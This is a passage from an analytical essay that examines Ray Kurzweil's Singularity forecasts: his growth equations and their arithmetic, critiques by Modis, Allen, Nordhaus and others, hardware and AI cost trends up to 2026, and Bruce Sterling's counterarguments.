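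Kurzweil's favourite case was the Human Genome Project, which began in 1990 with a fifteen-year schedule. He recalls that biochemists had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of the genome, and many thought the job would take a century. If the yearly output had then doubled every year, the project would have done only about 10% of the work after ten years, and the sceptics would have thought they were right, but it would have finished during the fourteenth year. The real project also finished slightly early.

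The gas comparison is weaker than the examples. Gas molecules move almost independently, so their differences average out. Chip companies watch one another, share suppliers and follow a common industry plan, and a war or a shortage can hit all of them at once. Some people concluded that Moore's law was simply a target that the industry kept meeting. Kurzweil counters with the good point that magnetic storage also improved exponentially, although it posed a different technical problem. But the problem of shared shocks remains, because graphs of the past century can show only that no shock so far has stopped the trend, and a century contains few really large shocks.

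### The equations

Kurzweil's model of computing has two main quantities. V is the power of computers, in calculations per second per dollar. W is the world's knowledge of how to build them. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge in proportion to the power of their computers:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V

Combining the two gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W, which is ordinary exponential growth.

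But his graph curves upwards, so he needs something faster. He adds spending on computing, N, and lets it grow exponentially as well, at a rate c₄. Now dW/dt = c₂NV. The percentage growth rate is proportional to N, so it rises exponentially too, and the result is a *double exponential*:

W = W₀ exp(k e^(c₄t)), where k is a constant

The formula Kurzweil printed in his 2001 essay contains a slip. It has the form (a^(bt))^(ct), which simplifies to a^(bct²), so the growth rate rises linearly, not exponentially. He gives the correct solution in the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*.

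Kurzweil calls the assumption that computing power is proportional to knowledge conservative, because innovations multiply one another. A faster circuit, a better chip layout and a better algorithm might each double a computer's speed, making it eight times faster in all. If computing power instead rises more than proportionally with knowledge (W), so that dW/dt = W² or W to any other exponent above 1, growth is hyperbolic and W reaches infinity at a finite date.

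The invented numerical examples below show the difference between these cases. Each starts at a size of 1 and grows at 5% a year at first.

| Assumption | Equation | 10 years | 20 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each advance makes the next one harder | dW/dt = 0.05√W | 1.6 | 2.3 | 12 |
| Growth in proportion to knowledge | dW/dt = 0.05W | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| The same, with spending growing at 2% a year | dW/dt = 0.05e^(0.02t)W | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.6 million |
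| Growth more than in proportion to knowledge | dW/dt = 0.05W² | 2 | infinite | – |

Kurzweil leaves the first case out of the appendix. He considers the last one and rejects it because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy, and because the data so far fit a double exponential. But finite resources would eventually stop a double exponential too, so only the fit to the data is a reason to prefer it.

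Kurzweil also derives the double exponential another way. He argues that the value of a network with n users is proportional to n log n, because each new user adds a little less for everybody else than the one before. If knowledge, W, works like a network, then dW/dt = W + W ln W. The solution is the double exponential exp(eᵗ − 1), although he prints exp(eᵗ), which is too large by a constant factor. He chose the n log n rule partly because it gives the curve he already had.

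For actual dates he uses a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

The formula gives 0.00001 calculations per second for 1900, or about one a day, and about 2.5 billion per second for 2000. If it continues to hold, $1,000 buys the power of one human brain in 2023 and of all human brains in 2049. These are the dates in the appendix, so its arithmetic is correct, but the curve has only been fitted up to 2000 and everything later is extrapolation.

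### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil also claims that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate in 2000. This figure comes from the slower of his two trends, in which the rate of innovation doubles every decade.

By 2010 the rate is twice that of 2000. Counting the whole decade at this final rate yields 10 × 2 = 20 years of progress. The next decade yields 40, the one after that 80, and the last decade of the century 10,240. The total is 20,460 years.

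But the rate is not that high for the whole decade, since it only gets there at the end. If it rises smoothly, the total is

(10 / ln 2) × (2¹⁰ − 1) ≈ 14,800 years

Two of his other figures suggest that he counted each decade at its final rate. In the essay, he expects a century of progress in 25 years. Counted that way, the first two decades bring 20 and 40 years of progress, and half of the third brings another 40. With smooth growth, it would take 30 years. In the book, he values the whole twentieth century at about 20 years of progress, where smooth growth gives 14. But he also says that the next 20 years of progress after 2000 would take until 2014, which fits neither method. The choice hardly matters for his broader claim, because the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth under both methods.

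The doubling of the rate of progress every decade matters much more. Kurzweil bases it on how quickly people adopt major inventions. He writes that the telephone took about half a century to come into wide use and the mobile phone only about a decade, which is a fivefold speed-up over roughly a hundred years. If adoption times had halved every decade throughout the twentieth century, fifty years would have shrunk to about eighteen days. Kurzweil says that the rate is *currently* doubling every decade, so it could have doubled more slowly in the past, but then the twentieth century amounted to far more than 20 years of progress. And if the rate rises only fivefold over the twenty-first century, that century will bring about 250 years of progress, not 20,000.

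The claim is also easy to misread. According to the Long Now summary of Kurzweil's talk, the next hundred years will bring changes equivalent to those of the last 20,000 years. But by his own figures, all the progress of the last 20,000 years would take less than 40 years at the year 2000's rate, because progress was so slow for nearly all of that time.

### Matching the brain

For the third step, Kurzweil needs to estimate how much computing a brain does. He multiplies 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and gets 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In the book he rounds this to 10¹⁶ for a machine that does the brain's job without copying every detail. He thinks closely simulating the behaviour of each neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹.

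Kurzweil has some evidence for the lower number. Lloyd Watts, a neuroscientist, wrote software that imitates a large part of the human auditory system and can locate and identify sounds in real time. Simulations like this one need about a thousandth of the computing that the neurons could in theory perform.

An error in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would matter less than one might expect. If the brain needs a thousand times more computing than he thought, the date on his curve is only nine years later. A factor of a million adds 17 years, and a factor of a billion adds 24. This tolerance for error is the great advantage of arguing from exponential growth, though it holds only while the growth lasts. It explains why people at the Thinking Machines workshop could disagree so widely about the brain and still mostly settle on a range of thirty years.

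Kurzweil acknowledges that hardware alone does not think. His main plan for the software is to copy the brain's methods. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling about every year, and researchers had already built models of about two dozen of the brain's several hundred regions. He expected models of all the regions by the mid-2020s. In 2001 he expected that by around 2030, robots the size of blood cells would travel through the brain's capillaries and record everything from close up.

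He also argues that the brain's design can't be impossibly complicated, because a fairly short genome specifies it. Most of the genome is repetitive, and by his estimate the rest would fit into about 100 million bytes, roughly the size of Microsoft Word at the time. The cerebellum, for example, contains more than half of the brain's neurons but repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times.

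However, a short design can be very hard to work out. Kurzweil uses the genome project as his model, but researchers knew how many letters the genome had and could calculate how much work was left. Nobody knows how many doublings of scanning data it takes to understand a brain, or whether more data is the main thing missing. AI Impacts, which studies AI forecasts, makes a similar complaint in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, where it says that Kurzweil argues the software will develop fast but never measures that speed in years or compares it with the speed of the hardware.

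In the essay Kurzweil mentioned a second way to get the software, which was to train large neural networks to understand language and then have the computers read all the world's books, magazines and scientific journals. This resembles what engineers later did. He thought computers would be able to read with understanding by the second decade of the century. But he called reverse engineering of the brain the "most compelling" scenario and gave it far more space.

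### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil expects superhuman minds to be partly human. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would communicate with neurons, first to provide virtual reality from inside the nervous system and then to add memory and thinking power. The biological part of a person's intelligence would stay about the same size while the artificial part doubled every year. By the 2030s the artificial part would be larger, but people would still think of the whole as themselves.

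This combines two of Vinge's routes, AI and intelligence amplification. It is also why Kurzweil sounds so much more cheerful than Vinge, since nobody has to confine a superhuman intelligence that is our own. Kurzweil recognised dangers such as engineered viruses and self-copying robots, but didn't see the Singularity itself as one.

The merger doesn't help establish the date, though, because Kurzweil's calculation counts all the computing power in the world, whether the computers are inside people's heads or in a warehouse. If they are in a warehouse, this step of his argument doesn't answer Vinge's example of the prisoner.

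Kurzweil also fairly sets out a puzzle about who would survive the merger. Suppose a machine copies his brain while he sleeps. The copy thinks it is Ray Kurzweil, but the original is still in bed, so the copy must be somebody else. Now suppose surgeons replace his neurons with artificial ones, one small group at a time. He feels like the same man at every stage, yet the end result is the same as if they had made the copy and destroyed the original. Kurzweil leaves the puzzle unsolved, and adds that our bodies constantly replace their particles anyway.

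### Why 2029 and 2045 are different claims

Kurzweil expected $1,000 of hardware to match a human brain by about 2020 and the software to take about another decade. So he predicted, and publicly bet, that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. He calls this stage "just the precursor" to the Singularity.

Kurzweil's 2029 claim is about the ability of one machine, while his 2045 claim is about the total amount of machine intelligence in the world. The first could come true without the second, for instance if hardware stopped improving in 2030. The second depends on something like the first, because hardware without the right software would not be intelligent. But human-level AI could arrive after 2029, in 2040 for example, and his calculation would still give 2045.

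The calculation itself is short, and AI Impacts give the page for each step:

1. One brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion people therefore perform 10²⁶.
2. By 2030 the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing, which is a billion lots of $1,000.
3. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. A year's worth of new computers will then provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶, equal to the whole human race.
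4. In the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶. A year's worth of new computers will provide 10³⁵, a billion times the human race.

Every multiplication is correct, but there is a problem between the third step and the fourth. An increase from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, so computing power per dollar would have to double about every five months between 2032 and 2045. Kurzweil normally says that it doubles about once a year, and he points out that a billionfold increase takes thirty years at that rate.

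His figure of 10¹⁷ for the early 2030s seems inconsistent with his other estimates. Elsewhere he says that by 2030, $1,000 of computing will equal a thousand brains, which is 10¹⁹. His figure for 2045 doesn't quite agree with the rest of his work either. The formula in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* doesn't reach 10²⁶ until 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, so a year's new computers would equal 24 million human races instead of a billion. That is still an enormous number, and four years is a small difference in a forecast of this length, but it means that 2045 is only a rough figure for "the 2040s".

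Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times the human race is a bigger problem. AI Impacts ask why the Singularity should wait for it. His only reason is that the computing of the early 2030s would not yet amount to a profound expansion of our intelligence. He could have chosen a thousand times or a million times instead, and the date depends heavily on the choice. The table assumes spending of $1 trillion a year throughout. The last column starts in 2032 from his figure of 10¹⁷ for $1,000.

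| New computing each year, compared with all human brains | Date on his fitted curve | Date if power per dollar doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2026 | 2032 |
| 1,000 times | 2034 | 2042 |
| 1 million times | 2042 | 2052 |
| 1 billion times | 2049 | 2062 |

AI Impacts also objects that Kurzweil counts the computers made in one year when he should count all the computers in use. This makes little difference, because when output doubles every year, the earlier years add up to about as much as the latest one, so the total is at most twice his figure.

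Kurzweil's calculation is not linked to his own definition of the Singularity. In the question-and-answer piece, he says that the Singularity comes when machines redesign themselves so quickly that unenhanced humans can't follow, which is Good's feedback loop. But he gets his date from a curve of calculations per second, based on a century of human engineering. In the book he says that the trend already includes the loop, because innovation would eventually become too fast for human minds and would need machine intelligence to continue. On this view smarter machines only keep progress on the curve. If Good was right and they push progress above it, human-level machines in 2029 might bring the Singularity long before 2045. If factories and experiments slow them down, the world could have its billionfold supply of computing in the 2040s and still change slowly enough for people to follow.

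## Do the growth curves support the forecast?

Kurzweil's date depends on curves that other people can check, and they began to do so as soon as his book came out.

### Who chose the milestones?

In September 2005 a blogger at the *Washington Monthly* agreed with Kurzweil about machine intelligence but was puzzled by one of his charts. The chart plots the time between major events against how long ago they happened, both on logarithmic scales, and the points fall close to a straight line. The line stops about thirty years before Kurzweil's book appeared, so the blogger extended it to the previous month and found that world-changing inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

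Kurzweil replied by email that nobody can validly extend a log-log chart, because its time axis can't go into the future. The chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past.

He was right about the axis, but this makes the chart weak evidence. Each step to the right goes from a million years ago to 100,000, then to 10,000, and so on, without ever reaching today. A line that slopes down at the same rate means the gap after each event is proportional to the event's age, so the gaps shrink towards zero at the present day, whenever that is.

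The blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argued that list makers produce this pattern automatically when they fix their timelines to the present. Suppose someone picks one great event from 1,600 years ago, one from 800 years ago, then 400, 200, 100 and 50. The gaps are 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years. This apparent acceleration comes entirely from the rule for choosing events. A Roman historian who used the same rule would have found history accelerating towards Roman times.

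Theodore Modis's 28 milestones, which Kurzweil used, nearly follow this rule. The first is the Big Bang, which Modis puts at 15.5 billion years ago, and the last is the internet, five years before his baseline of 2000. On average, each milestone is therefore about 2.2 times as old as the next.

Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, complained that Kurzweil had presented the data as fifteen independent lists when they were not independent. Modis had supplied the dates for one list, guessed those in another, and found a third online, where it was a biology professor's class assignment. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Only Carl Sagan's list covered the whole period with its own dates.

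At the end of *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), Modis went further and considered the possibility that there had been no large-scale acceleration at all. People remember fewer events the further back they look, and he thought this alone could explain the pattern.

Other researchers take the pattern more seriously. Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective. A Re-analysis*, showed that Modis's milestones fit a hyperbola much better than the exponential that Kurzweil claimed to see. The formula is

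milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t), where t is the calendar year

The fit is almost perfect, with an R² of 0.999. A separate list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov gives nearly the same curve, with a singularity in 2027. Korotayev thinks this reveals a real regularity in evolution, though he expects the pace to start slowing around that date instead of going to infinity.

But the list maker's rule gives almost the same formula. If one event happened A years ago and the next A/2 years ago, the gap between them is A/2 years, which is a rate of 2/A events per year. Since A is the present year minus t, the rate is 2 / (present − t). The only real difference is that Korotayev's curve goes to infinity in 2029 instead of 2000, which depends on the last few of the 28 milestones. Panov's list doesn't settle the matter either, because he may share everyone else's habits of memory. Lists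 from 1800 or 1900 would be a better test. The law would look real if their curves also went to infinity in about 2029, but not if each did so around the time its list was written.

Modis fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to his milestones and calculated when the next ones should arrive. The exponential predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021. The S-curve predicted the next one in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024), which grew out of a 2021 talk, Modis judged that none of the exponential's five milestones had occurred.

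In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) identifies a new milestone, the emergence of AI in 2023, which he considers comparable to the internet. That makes the latest gap between milestones 28 years, whereas the exponential had predicted 14 and the S-curve 38. The exponential did badly, since it predicted five milestones and only one occurred, but the S-curve was also wrong by ten years. This is a weak test, however, because Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. He now expects the next one in about 2050.

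### Must another method arrive?

Modis's main objection to Kurzweil was that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever, and that all such growth turns out to be the early part of an S-curve. Kurzweil accepted this for each method of computing, but not for the whole succession of them.

Modis answered that a chain of S-curves can be part of a larger S-curve. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, and Italy built its railways in three waves. In both cases the waves together form one large S-curve, which levelled off when there was nothing new to add. So new methods of computing may not always replace old ones, even though they have done so four times.

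This shows that growth must stop but not when. To find out, Modis tried to estimate how close current technologies were to their ceilings. Kurzweil often writes that we are at the "knee" of an exponential curve, the point where it starts to look explosive. Modis pointed out that exponentials have no knee. Stretching the vertical scale moves the apparent bend.

Modis then used the knee anyway, redefining it as the point where growth begins to have a serious effect on society. In his 2012 examples of American oil, world population and Moore's law, this point came at 7% to 13% of the final ceiling, leaving room for at most about 14-fold growth. In 2006 he had allowed a factor of 100 and concluded that computers would never exceed 10²⁵ operations per second, while Kurzweil expected 10⁵⁰ and beyond. But three examples are very few, and for Moore's law Modis had to assume the ceiling he was using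 as evidence.

Modis's forecasts show how hard it is to guess a ceiling. In 2012 he expected at most another eightfold increase in transistors per chip. The latest Intel processor in his data, Poulson, had 3.1 billion, which implies a limit of about 25 billion. In 2024 Nvidia announced the B200, a graphics processor made from two pieces of silicon with 104 billion transistors each. He also thought the internet boom was over for the time being, and that internet use outside America and the European Union would level off at 33% of the population before a later wave of growth. About three quarters of the world's people were online by 2025.

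An S-curve fitted to twentieth-century world population, Modis's favourite example, gives a ceiling of about 9 billion people. When he fitted the same kind of curve to the last two thousand years, he got 1.75 trillion. The curve alone couldn't show which ceiling was right. Modis gave good reasons not to believe the second number, but they were about how people live and how many children they want.

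The same is true of computing. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who shares much of Kurzweil's outlook on machine minds, complained in *The Singularity Is Far* that Kurzweil sees exponential trajectories everywhere. To know whether another method of computing will arrive, we have to look at the candidates, and we can learn more from their progress in the laboratory than from another century of data points.

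### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked a different step of the argument. They were willing to suppose that hardware would keep improving, but argued that the software would not be ready by 2045.

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes Allen and Greaves's argument that software as capable as a person would require a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains without that understanding, or a way to build something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

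Allen and Greaves called the obstacle to the first route the "complexity brake". When scientists study a natural system more closely, they usually find that they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories than they expected. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes Allen and Greaves as writing that understanding the brain is "getting harder as we learn more". If so, doubling the scanning data will not double our understanding, and may even show how little we understood. Copying a brain would not avoid the problem, because engineers must know which details matter before they can leave any out. The AI programs of the time, such as chess players, were brittle and could do only one thing.

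Kurzweil replied in the same magazine later that month, in *Don't Underestimate the Singularity*. He made three main points.

- Software also improves exponentially. A report to the White House had described a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003. That is a 43-million-fold improvement. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.
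- The brain can't have as many unique parts as Allen and Greaves suggested, because the genome is too short to specify them.
- They had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law. Kurzweil answered with his comparison between technology and a gas.

The first point is the best, although planning problems are an unusually favourable example because mathematicians knew exactly what a solution was and could time how long it took to find one. Nobody could state the problem of general intelligence that clearly in 2011. The genome argument has the same weakness as in his book, since a short design can still be hard to work out.

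Since then, the third route has made by far the most progress, because engineers learned to train neural networks. The complexity brake applies to people who must understand a mind before they can build one, and engineers can train a network without that understanding. Allen and Greaves may well have been right about neuroscience, which still has no complete account of how the brain thinks, but they were wrong to assume that AI built from scratch would need careful hand-design. Kurzweil favoured the route they correctly judged to be hard, but his argument that better algorithms would add to the gains from better hardware has held up well.

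### What economists found

If accelerating technology were about to transform everything, economists should see some sign of it in their data. William Nordhaus, who won the 2018 Nobel prize for economics, looked for one. He circulated his first results in 2015 and published the final version as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021).

Nordhaus defines the singularity as a boundary after which rapid improvement in computing and AI sharply increases economic growth. Whether this happens depends mainly on how easily computers and other information capital can replace other inputs, especially human labour, which economists measure with the *elasticity of substitution*. If it is above 1, cheap capital can take over more and more of the work. Below 1, the work computers can't do limits growth, and further improvements in computing matter less and less.

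Robin Hanson describes one of the simulations in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. In this simulation, the supply of labour stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective every year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Economic growth speeds up even though the rate of innovation never changes, because capital earns a growing share of income.

A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the amount of effective capital grows by 10% a year and capital starts with a third of all income. Output then grows by a third of 10%, or 3.3% a year. With an elasticity of 1.25, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share rises by 2% a year. After 35 years capital earns half of all income and output grows by 5% a year. After about 145 years its share is 90% and growth is 9%. (Saving part of the extra output to buy more capital would make this happen faster.)

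Nordhaus took six predictions from his model and checked them mostly against American data. According to Hanson's summary of the early version, the data moved in the opposite direction from four of the six. For example, productivity growth was slowing down when it should have been speeding up. Capital's share of income was rising, as the model predicts, but it was far below 100%. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity would not come before 2100.

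These tests are good evidence that the computer revolution up to the mid-2010s was not already turning into an economic singularity. They are weaker evidence against one in the 2040s. In the simplified version above, growth takes 35 years to go from 3.3% to 5%, and a few bad recessions could hide a change of that size. The tests also rely on the economy's past behaviour as a guide to how easily machines can replace people, which AI might change.

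In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb studied how much work it takes to keep progress going by dividing a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay would not look like more effort.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" used Moore's law as its leading example. The number of transistors on a chip had grown by about 35% a year since 1971, doubling every two years. But keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher's contribution to the growth rate had therefore fallen by about 7% a year, or by half every decade. Research productivity had also fallen in work on crop yields and in medicine. In the American economy as a whole,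 research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41.

In Kurzweil's equations, growth speeds up as spending rises. In the chip industry, research effort rose 18-fold, yet transistor counts kept growing at the same rate. The comparison isn't exact, because his spending variable covers more than research, but it suggests that he left out something important. Each advance made the next one harder, and the extra researchers only just offset the added difficulty.

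The chip industry sustained exponential growth for fifty years under these conditions, so the study doesn't imply that progress is about to stop. But that growth required more and more researchers, and their supply is limited unless machines can do the research themselves.

Teresa Fort and colleagues questioned the wider conclusion in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They followed the patents of American firms over 45 years and found that the number of patents per researcher had risen. They think other forces are holding down economic growth. However, patents are an uncertain measure of ideas, and the result does not change the finding about Moore's law.

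### What the curves have done since 2005

Clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, was the first of the growth curves to flatten. Kurzweil's book gives it a doubling time of 2.7 years. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 gigahertz in 2004. If the trend had continued, chips would run at about 1,000 gigahertz by 2026, but the fastest run at around 6.

For decades, smaller transistors had needed proportionally less power, so engineers could run them faster without overheating the chip. That stopped working in the mid-2000s, when they could no longer lower the voltage. Designers switched to chips that do many calculations in parallel, which happens to suit neural networks well.

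Transistor counts held up better. Intel's Pentium 4 had 125 million in 2004, and each half of Nvidia's B200 had 104 billion twenty years later, a doubling about every two years. But each half of the B200 has about seven times the area of the Pentium 4, so transistors per square millimetre doubled only about every three years. The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected to take over have arrived only in part. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but they still make processors mainly by packing transistors onto flat silicon.

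Kurzweil cared most about computing per dollar, which has clearly fallen behind his forecast. His fitted formula predicts that $1,000 would buy about 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card that went on sale that year for $1,999, does about 10¹⁴ at ordinary 32-bit precision, or 5 × 10¹³ per $1,000, a thousandth of the predicted figure. Inflation since 2000 explains a factor of about two, and a card like this can do roughly sixteen times as many calculations with 4-bit numbers, which AI programs can often use. After both adjustments, the card still falls short by a factor of about thirty.

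The card represents a little over fourteen doublings in 25 years from the formula's value for 2000, or one every 21 months. Kurzweil thought the doubling time was already down to a year and would keep getting shorter. He got his double exponential by dividing the performance of processors by their price, and Modis warned in 2006 that if both follow S-curves, the ratio can just as easily grow more slowly than an exponential.

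Kurzweil's date of 2045 for the Singularity depends on $1,000 buying 10²⁶ calculations per second. Reaching that level from the RTX 5090 would take another 41 doublings, which would last until the 2090s at the slower pace of 21 months each. At that pace, an error of a factor of a thousand would shift the date by about seventeen years, compared with nine on Kurzweil's curve.

But AI developers bought more computing instead of waiting for it to become cheap. Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing used to train the leading AI models had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) links to an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity was doubling every seven months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, equivalent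 to doubling in just under nine months.

If computing becomes 1.5 times cheaper every year, spending must rise by about 70% a year for capacity to grow 2.6-fold annually. Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. This is the spending loop in Kurzweil's theory, and it has been stronger than he expected. It will reach an economic limit before any physical one, because spending that grows by 70% a year rises more than a hundredfold in nine years, and no industry can sustain that for long without taking up the whole economy.

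The fastest curve is one that Kurzweil never drew, the fall in the price of a given level of AI performance. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) use five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess, and look for the cheapest model that could reach each score at different dates. The price of reaching a given score fell by about 47% every quarter, or 13-fold a year.

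In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, about 725 times less. That drop was unusually steep; on average, prices fell 7- to 10-fold a year for games and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics. Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 75-fold a year, and two years later they fall by 4.7-fold a year.

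Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI had earlier found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at five- to tenfold. Roodman and Bye say their numbers should not be read as exact, and Nils Lehr, a reader of their article, pointed out that AI companies run at a loss, so investors may be subsidizing part of the fall. Still, no plausible subsidy could produce a 13-fold drop year after year.

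Hardware accounts for only a small part of the fall in AI's price. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI has been getting cheaper six times faster than computing, which implies that computing becomes about 1.5 times cheaper each year. The remaining factor of eight or nine comes from better algorithms, smaller models that learn from larger ones, and competition on price. AI Impacts had complained that Kurzweil never measured how fast software improves. Somebody has since done so and found that it improves much faster than the hardware he measured.

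| Quantity | What Kurzweil expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Clock speed | Doubles every 2.7 years | Less than doubled in two decades |
| Transistors per chip | Doubles every two years, until 2019 at the latest | Still doubles about every two years on the largest chips, which have grown |
| Computing per dollar | Doubles every year, then faster | Doubles about every 21 months |
| Total AI computing | No separate forecast | Grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, largely through higher spending |
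| Price of a given AI test score | No forecast | Falls about 13-fold a year |

### From cheap computing to superhuman minds

Kurzweil's forecast combines two inferences, and the evidence for them is very different. The first is that computing will keep getting cheaper because it has done so in the past. He correctly predicted that prices would fall for decades, and they did so even after clock speeds stopped rising and despite several predictions that Moore's law would end. But he got the rate wrong, and a small error in a growth rate produces an enormous error in the forecast after forty years. Extending the current trend to 2045 carries the same risk.

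The second inference is from cheaper computing to superhuman intelligence. In 2005 Kurzweil based it on a comparison between computers and the brain, but the price of computing could not show that the software needed for such intelligence would follow the hardware.

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured how well they predicted the next piece of text. The models' error fell smoothly, by about 11% for every tenfold increase in computing. This gave developers direct evidence that more computing would produce a better model, which Kurzweil never had. But 11% is a small improvement for ten times the computing. The curve also measures errors in predicting text, and it doesn't show how much computing superhuman intelligence would require.

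The falling price of AI performance has a similar gap. It shows how quickly an ability becomes cheap after some model has acquired it, but doesn't directly show anything about abilities that no model has yet. If a model can't solve a problem at all, a 13-fold price cut doesn't help. But cheap attempts are very useful where a computer can check the answers. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in a thousand tries, and if the price keeps falling 13-fold a year, those thousand tries will cost as much as one does today in under three years. This works for a mathematical proof or code with good tests, but much less well for a business strategy or a theory of history, because someone still has to decide which of the thousand answers is right.

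## 2004 to 2013: Sterling's argument that it is not coming

Kurzweil's other critics argued with him about growth curves, their limits and software. Sterling said little about the curves and instead asked what "intelligence" meant, what had happened to earlier ideas like the Singularity, and who would pay for it. Some of his answers go back to a speech he gave ten years before his Long Now talk.

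### "No revolution continues forever"

In *Science or Fiction*, a talk to a San Francisco design conference in October 1994, Sterling (1994) said he wanted to find the limits of the computer revolution. He said the twentieth century was full of dead revolutions and this one would presumably end too. The text circulated on a mailing list, and the person who put it online thought it authentic but had not checked.

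To Sterling, physics seemed unlikely to end progress in computing. Chips were doubling in power every eighteen months. The speed of light limits the size of a fast chip, but engineers can link a hundred chips, or a million. He didn't see human ability as a great obstacle either. Few people can program really well, but he thought 1% of the world's 5.7 billion people, or 57 million, was plenty. High prices and software patents did some harm, though he could imagine other ways to run the industry.

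Sterling worried more about politics. He predicted that governments would discover that some part of the computer revolution had escaped their control. Their experts would shrug and say they should have arrested Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak, the founders of Apple, in 1977. Voters would not accept this and would demand that the government arrest somebody now. "Any time power surfaces, politicians will arise to manage that power," he said. He did not assume that the politicians would win, and could also picture crowds in the streets burning the censors.

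Sterling's later argument that a Singularity would need permission from people in power starts in this speech. But he also warned against judging too early, saying that people always overestimate what will happen in five years and underestimate what can happen in fifty. Fifty years from 1994 is 2044, one year before Kurzweil's date for the Singularity.

### Six arguments

Sterling gave his Long Now talk on 11 June 2004, and the recording, *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, lasts an hour and a quarter. Three days after the talk, Brand (2004) condensed it to a page or two in *Bruce Sterling*, and most of the lines quoted from the talk come from that summary. Brand kept the jokes and the conclusions but must have cut much of the reasoning between them, so Sterling may have argued more carefully than the summary suggests. One listener, in the online discussion *One for the Copper Tops* (2004),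 took from the talk a key point that Brand never states outright: the theory assumes that many people and institutions will *let* a Singularity happen.

In January 2013 the website Edge (2013) published answers from many writers and scientists to the question of what people should worry about. In his very short essay, Sterling told people not to worry about the Singularity. The talk and the essay together contain six arguments.

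| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | If the premises are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition (2004) | The theory depends on "intelligence", and nobody has defined it | The infinite speed comes from careless words | Refutes forecasts that need a scale of intelligence |
| End of history (2004) | People have often announced an end of history, and history went on | It will go on this time | Lowers the odds |
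| Precedents (2004) | The atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses looked like complete breaks, and society absorbed them | Society would absorb this too | Lowers the odds, if the cases are alike |
| Passive believers (2004) | Believers think a curve will do the work, so they do none | Their confidence is no sign that anything is coming | Explains the belief, but does not refute it |
| Symptoms (2013) | An approaching Singularity would have visible symptoms, and there are none | It is not happening | A factual claim that events can test |
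| Demand (2004 and 2013) | A Singularity needs money and powerful backers, and nobody with either wants one | Nobody will bring it about | Refutes the forecast; events can test it |

### Dividing by zero

Sterling blamed the infinite speed on the undefined word "intelligence" and compared the mistake to dividing by zero. Hyperbolic growth does involve dividing by zero, which happens in year 20 in the formula x = 20/(20 − t). But a vague idea of intelligence doesn't cause it. In Yudkowsky's example, computers that design faster computers also reach infinity, and the only quantity involved is speed, which is measurable.

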